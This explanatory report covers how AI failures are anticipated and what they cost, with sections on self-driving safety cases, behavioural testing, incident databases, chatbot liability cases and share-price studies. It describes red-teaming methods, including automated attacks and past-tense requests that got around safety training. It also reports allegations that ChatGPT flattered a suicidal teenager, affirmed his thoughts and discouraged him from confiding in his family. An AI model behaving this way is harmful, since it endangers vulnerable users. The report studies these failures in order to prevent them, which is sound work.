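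None of the companies had published results on existing gender benchmarks, so it is unclear what they had tested before release. The public benchmarks would have hidden most of the problem anyway. In IJB-A, a set of faces released by NIST, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's program had kept its error rate for each group on IJB-A, its overall error would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

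### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

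The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms.

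Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, but its software could not assign a pedestrian that goal. The company trained its operators on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department that might have noticed that the software's design left out a hazard covered in operator training.

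The division relied on the operator instead. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

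After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, account for jaywalking and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber could have obtained the information needed for these changes without a crash.

### From counting miles to arguing for safety

Two years before the crash, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, had calculated how far self-driving cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at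 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years with the same fleet. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", but injuries and minor crashes are common enough for a few million miles to be informative.

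The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who agreed with the conclusion but pointed out this assumption. Developers change their software often, and each change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current version.

Driving companies therefore needed to combine road miles with other kinds of evidence. Many adopted the safety case, which the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. A developer starts with a general claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on a given set of roads. It divides this into narrower claims, such as that the car detects people wherever they cross, predicts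 their paths and can stop in time. Then it supports each claim with evidence from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. If Uber had written a safety case for Tempe, it would have had no evidence to support the claim about people crossing away from crosswalks.

A developer can also write a persuasive case for an unsafe car by leaving out a claim or accepting weak evidence. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, tries to guard against this by assessing the argument's credibility separately, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). The company also treats approval as provisional. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company checks after release whether its cars still meet the measures it based the approval on.

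Safety cases are now part of international regulation. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have audited safety management, show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it on the road (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Presenting the draft, Japan's representative said it relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

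By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, roughly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. The company says they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) that an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate for Waymo's cars, 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. But Waymo had to carry passengers before it could collect data on this scale.

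A system that performed well on average could still have a specific weakness. According to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

### Testing one behaviour at a time

Developers of language software borrowed a smaller-scale method, the individual test cases that software engineers write for each component. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, adapted the idea to models that process language. A developer lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes tests for each ability. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types:

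- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a particular way.

Templates reduce the work of writing tests. A program can fill in "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" to produce hundreds of sentences such as "I didn't love the flight", all of which should count as negative.

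Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Google's commercial model failed 76.4% of the negation examples. Replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline changed its answer in 20.8% of cases. When the researchers added a plainly negative phrase to a tweet, the model rated the tweet more positive 34.6% of the time. Microsoft's and Amazon's products had similar weaknesses, and all three companies' models failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

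These are failure rates on sentences written to test a weakness. They are a poor guide to the share of customers' texts that a model gets wrong, since few reviews may contain such a sentence. But developers could use them to identify the fault, which they could not do from a single accuracy score. A team that had already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively found new bugs it could act on. In a separate experiment, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

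The method is harder to apply to current chatbots, because a free-form answer rarely matches a single label and someone has to judge whether it passes. Developers still use the basic form, including in tests that companies build from their own agents' incidents.

### Scoring failures in advance

Before writing such tests, a team has to decide which failures to test for. Aerospace and car engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis for this. They go through a product part by part, ask how each part could fail and what would follow, and give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the consequences are, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detectability is how likely existing checks are to miss it. In the traditional version, engineers multiply the scores into a risk priority number of up to 1,000, work on the failures with the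 highest numbers first, and then score them again.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) made failure analysis part of a procedure companies can use to audit their own AI systems before release. The auditors first define what the system is for and whom it could harm. Next they map the people and teams involved and begin the failure analysis, so that the testers will have a list of failures to look for. They then collect documents about the model and its data, and test the system, partly by trying to make it fail. Finally, they weigh the likelihood and severity of the problems they found and agree on a plan for fixing them.

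An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an online pharmacy is about to release a chatbot, and its team scores three failure modes.

| Failure mode (invented) | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States twice the safe dose of a medicine | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Quotes an old delivery price | 3 | 8 | 7 | 168 |
| Answers in the wrong language | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

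The team could add a program that checks every dose in an answer against a medical database. If this cut the detectability score from 8 to 2, the first product would fall from 160 to 40. But a team that followed the numbers strictly would fix the delivery price first.

The scores are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is 3.3 times as bad. If the pharmacy had numbered its top severity category 12 instead of 10, the categories would stay in the same order, but the dosing error would score 192 and move into first place. Occurrence scores have the same problem. A 2 might mean a failure in one use out of 100,000 and an 8 a failure in one out of 50, which is 2,000 times as often, but multiplying the scores counts it as only four times as often.

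Multiplying estimated rates by estimated costs would make more sense, but the team may have neither estimate for a new product. In 2019, the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight. AI companies rarely publish analyses of this kind, so it is hard to tell how many carry them out in 2026.

### Learning from other companies' failures

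A team with no record of its own product in use can still learn from the failures of similar products. Airlines and aircraft makers have shared records of accidents and near misses for decades. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no such record, and introduced the AI Incident Database to provide one. Members of the public can submit reports, which editors group by incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Tay, for example, is incident 6 and has 28 reports.

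The AI Incident Database held more than 1,000 reports in 2020 and more than 3,300 four years later, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By 13 January 2025 its reports covered 874 incidents. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) sorts these by type of failure to see whether developers were worrying about the right ones. Many new events resemble old ones, and the database's editors record them as variants. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds the earlier incidents a new report resembles, since checking by hand gets slower as the collection grows.

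Developers can use the database to identify failure modes, but not to estimate failure rates. It records failures that journalists, researchers and investigators noticed, but not how often people used each system without trouble. Self-driving cars are an exception, because there are figures for the distance they drive. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with injury or property damage in the United States fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The number of incidents still nearly doubled, because miles driven rose by a factor of 3.3. These rates are rough, since the 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's announcements. Outsiders usually have no comparable usage figures for chatbots.

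*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends caution about incident trends. In its data on self-driving cars, the number of incidents rose slightly over time and the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant.

### Planning for errors during design

For *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (2021), Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 people who built language products at a large technology company. Many teams either did not prototype the user's experience of the AI or prototyped only the ideal case, in which the system understands everything. The interviewees blamed tight schedules and a lack of tools.

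In response, Hong and colleagues designed the AI Playbook. A team answers a few questions about the product it plans, and the tool generates scenarios in which the product is likely to succeed or fail. Microsoft's *HAX Playbook*, the public version, also explains how to simulate the failures with little effort, for example before a working model exists, and lets teams export the scenarios to their task-tracking software. A team planning a voice assistant might learn that users need a way to correct a misheard name, which is much easier to add to a sketch than to a released product.

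The interviews cover one company and may not be typical. The tool has not moved far beyond its original purpose, and Microsoft describes it as a preview for conversational agents and text prediction. A fixed set of questions works better for a product with a narrow use than for a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

### Red-teaming language models

Developers began testing general-purpose chatbots the way Tay's attackers had, by deliberately provoking failures. This is called red-teaming, after military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. Testers also report how they produced the failures, according to *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods.

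In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid workers to hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot and try to get it to say something harmful. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and continued from the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success at the end of the conversation. The team published the 38,961 attacks it collected. The harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice.

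The workers attacked four kinds of model in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The first kind had no safety measures. The second had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated several replies and showed only those that another model rated least harmful. Developers had trained the fourth on people's judgements of which replies were better, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only this fourth kind became harder to attack as the models grew. Size made no clear difference for the others, so developers could not count on larger models to be safer without further training.

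Paying people to write attacks limits how many a company can collect. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated the work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote test questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text labelled the answers. The researchers found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They generated questions in several ways, from prompting the first model to rewarding it whenever a question drew an offensive answer. The methods differed in how varied and difficult their questions were.

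Automated attackers can find inputs that people would not think of. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no human participant got a reply that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, while the automated search got many. But one prompt the search counted as a success was "How do I find out if my cat is a good friend of mine?" The chatbot politely answered that cats are not sentient and cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier rated this answer 98.7% likely to be toxic. Most readers would call the answer wrong or tactless, not toxic. A program rewarded for high scores will find the classifier's mistakes as well as the chatbot's, so people still have to read a sample of the results. Researchers are still studying how to judge whether an attack succeeded, as in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

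Developers who automate testing still have to decide which failures to look for. Perez and colleagues' classifier could flag offensive language, but it would have missed a polite answer that recommended a fatal dose. Human testers are also limited, because they look for the weaknesses that their instructions, knowledge and imagination suggest. Nobody had thought of the past-tense requests that got around safety training, for example.

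The share of a red team's attacks that succeed also doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. If 5% of the team's attempts work, the failure rate among customers could be far lower, because few of them are trying to cause harm. It could also be higher for a failure that nobody on the team tried to provoke.

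## Chatbots in public use: harm to users and legal responsibility, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By August 2025 it reported more than 700 million weekly users, according to a petition in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). At that scale, a failure that affects one user in a million each week affects 700 people.

Red teams had mostly tried to provoke offensive or dangerous replies, but most users asked practical questions and acted on the answers, or confided in a chatbot for months. When some of them lost money or came to harm, courts had to consider whether the company was responsible, which depends partly on whether it should have foreseen the failure.

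### The refund Air Canada refused

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after they had travelled.

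Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months asking for the money. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the claim met every condition.

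Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

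The tribunal found that Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and should have paid $979.48, so it awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (Two of the tribunal's additions are out by $10 each, and its own list of fares and taxes gives a difference of $670.88.)

The decision carries little legal weight. In a mailing list post, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case is also a doubtful example of a language model inventing a policy. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may have been following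 a script.

Whatever technology the chatbot used, a tester could easily have found the failure by asking it about each of the airline's policies and comparing its answers with the policy pages. This is a minimum functionality test of the kind that CheckList recommends.

### Questions that Google's tests had not included

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes from search results. Within about two weeks, people were sharing absurd summaries on social media, including one that advised using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

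In a post titled *AI Overviews*, Google said that before launch it had red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries and tested it on a proportion of real search traffic. But practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before it went viral, so a sample of typical queries would almost certainly have missed it. Few websites discuss the question seriously, and the AI Overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its site. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum.

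Google calls a topic with little reliable content a "data void". The model took its answer about rocks from a source and reported it accurately, so a test that only checked whether summaries matched their sources would have counted the answer as correct.

Google's testers could hardly have guessed the query, but they could have anticipated this type of failure. Using the kind of failure analysis car makers use, they would have examined each stage of the product, including the choice of sources, and considered what would happen if the only source was a joke. They could then have based test queries on known satirical articles instead of on what users usually ask.

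Google made more than a dozen changes to address types of failure rather than individual queries. These included better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and limits on user-written content where it might mislead. Google also stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not proved helpful. Google still listed data voids as a problem to manage in a later guide to the feature.

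Google said that it had found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure covers potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it leaves out overviews that are wrong but break no policy. Because it counts unique queries, it also gives a question that a million people ask the same weight as one that a single person asks. Google said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

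### Raine v. OpenAI

A single answer misled Air Canada's customer, and a tester could have checked it against the airline's policy. The best-known case against OpenAI concerns thousands of messages over several months. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, affirmed his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family about them and gave him information he used to end his life.

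The Raines attribute this to the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. They point to its memory of personal details, its humanlike expressions of empathy and its sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Sycophancy also led OpenAI to withdraw an update to the model that April. They also allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

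According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. OpenAI advertised the software as up to 99.8% accurate at detecting such content, according to the same complaint. If the allegation is true, the detector's accuracy did not help because the product was not designed to act on the results.

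The complaint also compares two test results for GPT-4o that OpenAI published in August 2025 alongside a later model, GPT-5. In a category covering instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers gave it one harmful request at a time but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The Raines argue that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single requests, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

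The two scores come from different tests, so the multi-turn test may also have contained harder requests. As with an agent's long tasks, more turns also mean more chances to fail. If 20 independent replies are each 98.5% likely to be safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 74%. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might first suggest a suicide hotline and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent, a change that a test of single replies cannot detect.

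OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors that predated his use of it by several years, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

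Both accounts could be accurate, because ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times and also given replies that put him in danger. The number of good replies can't decide the case, just as a high average score can't rule out a severe failure.

As of January 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. On 3 February, a San Francisco judge combined the case with 11 others for joint management and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported the step, and Matthew Raine had opposed it.

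At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of such suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, a procedural step that did not address the merits of the cases (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

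On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits of their own against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

### Why foreseeability matters

Whether a company is legally liable for harm caused by its product depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Under negligence law, a company must take reasonable care to prevent harms it could reasonably foresee. Product liability law focuses on the product instead of the company's conduct, but foreseeability matters there too. According to the Raine complaint, a design is defective under California law if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh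 its benefits. The company must also warn of dangers it knew about, or could have known about given the science of the time.

The two sides in Raine disagree about what OpenAI could have predicted. The plaintiffs say in their complaint that Adam Raine's death was not an "unforeseen edge case", and they quote Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". In its answer, as quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes the harm in part to Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

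The outcome may depend on how narrowly the court describes the event. Courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. OpenAI could easily have predicted that some distressed teenagers would confide in a chatbot that is always available, though not this particular series of conversations. OpenAI also wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, which would help the Raines much more if it learned this before April 2025 than afterwards.

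Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The law firm K&L Gates, in *AI Product Liability* (2026), describes this as one of the questions that early cases are testing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

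### What European and Californian law require

Legislators have started to write foresight and reporting into law directly, although the broadest European duty is not yet in force.

| Law | Main duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assess foreseeable risks and misuse, and report serious incidents | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
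| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people whom defective products injure, including software | Applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| California Senate Bill 243 | Maintain and publish a suicide-prevention protocol for companion chatbots | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 |

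Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers must then reduce the risks, test the system and revise the analysis as they collect data from its use.

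These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Providers will have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk under the Act, so Article 9 would not usually cover one that a teenager uses for homework.

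The new Product Liability Directive may affect chatbots more. It explicitly treats software as a product, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company can generally avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt.

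California's reporting law, Senate Bill 53, applies to developers of the most capable models and mainly addresses catastrophes. The critical safety incidents it covers include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They also include injuries that result from a model being stolen or its developer losing control of it. A single death after conversations like those alleged in Raine would not normally qualify as a critical safety incident.

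Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, rules out an argument like Air Canada's. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Real anticipation or paperwork

Supporters of these duties can argue that a company that must pay for foreseeable harm has a reason to look for it before release. Because a company can be liable for dangers it could have known about, it does not avoid liability by not testing, and records of any tests it ran are evidence of care. Air Canada might have had a better case if it could have shown that it regularly checked its chatbot against its policies. Compulsory incident reports could also fill gaps in voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database.

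The opposing argument is that a regulator can check that a document exists much more easily than it can judge the thinking behind it. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, requires operators to report each year on their protocols and on how many times they referred users to crisis services. If ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to such services as often as OpenAI says, those referrals would raise the total, whatever else the chatbot told him. A higher total could mean that the chatbot had become better at recognising distress, that more distressed people were using it, or that it was worsening the distress of more users.

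Liability can discourage honest testing. OpenAI published the multi-turn scores that made GPT-4o look worse, and the Raines' lawyers used them against the company. Another company's lawyers might decide it is safer to run fewer realistic tests or keep the results private. Companies can also be liable for dangers they could have known about, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because a plaintiff without the company's data may struggle to prove what a test would have found.

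So far, there is clearer evidence of companies fixing chatbot failures than of anticipating them. Air Canada promised to update its chatbot after Moffatt complained, and Google changed AI Overviews after the screenshots spread. OpenAI added parental controls after the Raines sued, and in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) it announced changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time. Publicity alone may explain some of these changes, since Google acted without a court case, and companies also worry about share prices and insurance. None of these changes shows that a company found a failure earlier because a law required it to look.

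A legal duty is more likely to make developers anticipate failures if it requires a failure rate as well as a plan. Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. A provider might commit, for example, to no more than one dangerous reply in 100,000 long conversations. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 such conversations without a dangerous reply to support that claim with 95% confidence. But the provider chooses the threshold, and a lenient one would be much cheaper to meet.

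## What failures have cost companies, and how far practice has changed, 2021 to 2026

Companies can lose customers and market value over an AI failure even if nobody sues. If these losses are large, a company has a commercial reason to look for failures before release, whatever the law requires. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) cites a 2017 survey in which 78% of chief marketing officers were concerned that algorithm errors threatened their brands' reputations. Infosys, an IT services company, later surveyed more than 1,500 executives in five countries about AI incidents, and Springer Professional reports that damage to reputation weighed more heavily than financial loss.

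It is harder to establish what failures actually cost. Even in the two best-known cases, the model's error was only part of the story.

### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them. It set its offers partly with software that forecast what each house would sell for some months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. On 2 November Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It also announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

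Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Prices had risen unusually fast in early 2021 and then slowed, which is a distribution shift for a model trained on earlier sales. But managers decided how many houses to buy based on the forecasts. Zillow was also short of workers to repair the houses, so it held the houses longer while the market changed.

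A company that buys houses can still lose money using a model that forecasts prices well on a held-out test. Suppose half of the model's forecasts are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so they are right on average, and the company offers each owner the forecast price. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company overpays for three quarters of the houses it buys. Across all its purchases, it overpays by an average of 2.5%, or $10,000 on a $400,000 house. A test on past sales would not reveal this, because it would include houses whose owners would have refused the company's offer.

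Zillow lost its own money, and many of the people who sold it houses got a good price. The case gives companies a strong reason to test a model before risking money on it, but it provides little evidence about brand damage.

### Bard's mistake about a telescope

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT. A promotional example showed an answer from Bard that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% that day, which cut its market value by about $100 billion.

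The model made the error, but people at Google put it in an advertisement without checking. Investors also had other reasons to sell. Microsoft had presented a search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February, and Google's presentation in Paris the next day disappointed many observers. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, but its shares did not fall in the same way when a blogger pointed them out the following week.

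This suggests that investors worried less about one wrong fact than about Google losing its lead in search, though nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was due to each. By mid-May, Alphabet's shares were above their earlier price.

### Measuring the effect on share prices

With one company, it is almost impossible to separate a failure from other news. Researchers therefore average over many failures in an event study. They estimate how each company's shares would have moved without the event and subtract this from how they did move. In a simple version:

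Expected return = α + β × market return

Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The researchers estimate α and β from the company's returns on ordinary days. β is the percentage by which its shares usually move when the market moves by 1%. On the day Alphabet's shares fell, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.1%. Assuming for illustration that α is 0 and β is 1.2, Alphabet's expected return was −1.3% and its abnormal return was −6.4%.

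Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, because news can leak early or spread slowly, and call the sum the cumulative abnormal return. When they average it over many companies, unrelated good and bad news should mostly cancel out, unless the failures tend to coincide with other bad news, as Bard's did.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied the method to 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, perhaps because one failing service makes up more of a small company's business. Recent failures also had a stronger effect than earlier ones.

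Investors reacted most to failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. A company that cared only about its share price would therefore have the least reason to look for failures of fairness. Buolamwini and Gebru found such failures in face analysis, where error rates for darker-skinned women were much higher than the overall rate suggested.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger figure, an average short-term loss of 21.04%, but it covers only five American firms. With so few firms, one very bad result can account for most of the average. If one firm had lost 80%, for instance, the other four would need to have lost an average of only 6.3% to produce the same figure.

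The number is also implausible as an estimate for a typical incident. Zillow's shares fell by about as much when it closed an entire business and announced it would cut a quarter of its staff. Durongkadej and colleagues found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them, but this may be because struggling firms are more likely to have incidents. The researchers estimated the loss across the rest of the financial industry at 0.13% over three days.

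### A warning from research on cyberattacks

Economists have run event studies of cyber incidents for more than 20 years, and most concluded that the incidents reduced companies' value. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, checked whether this conclusion depended on how researchers calculated the margin of error. They narrowed 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022.

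The main corrected analysis covered 126 of the incidents, at 48 companies. The average three-day loss was 0.78%, close to earlier estimates. With the usual calculation, this loss was 2.4 standard errors from zero, beyond the threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. After two corrections, it was only 1.0.

One correction allows for share prices swinging more than usual around an incident, and the other for similar companies' shares moving together, which makes 126 incidents less informative than 126 independent ones would be. If the average correlation between n companies is r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)r). In this data r was only 0.012, but with 48 companies that still makes the standard error 25% larger.

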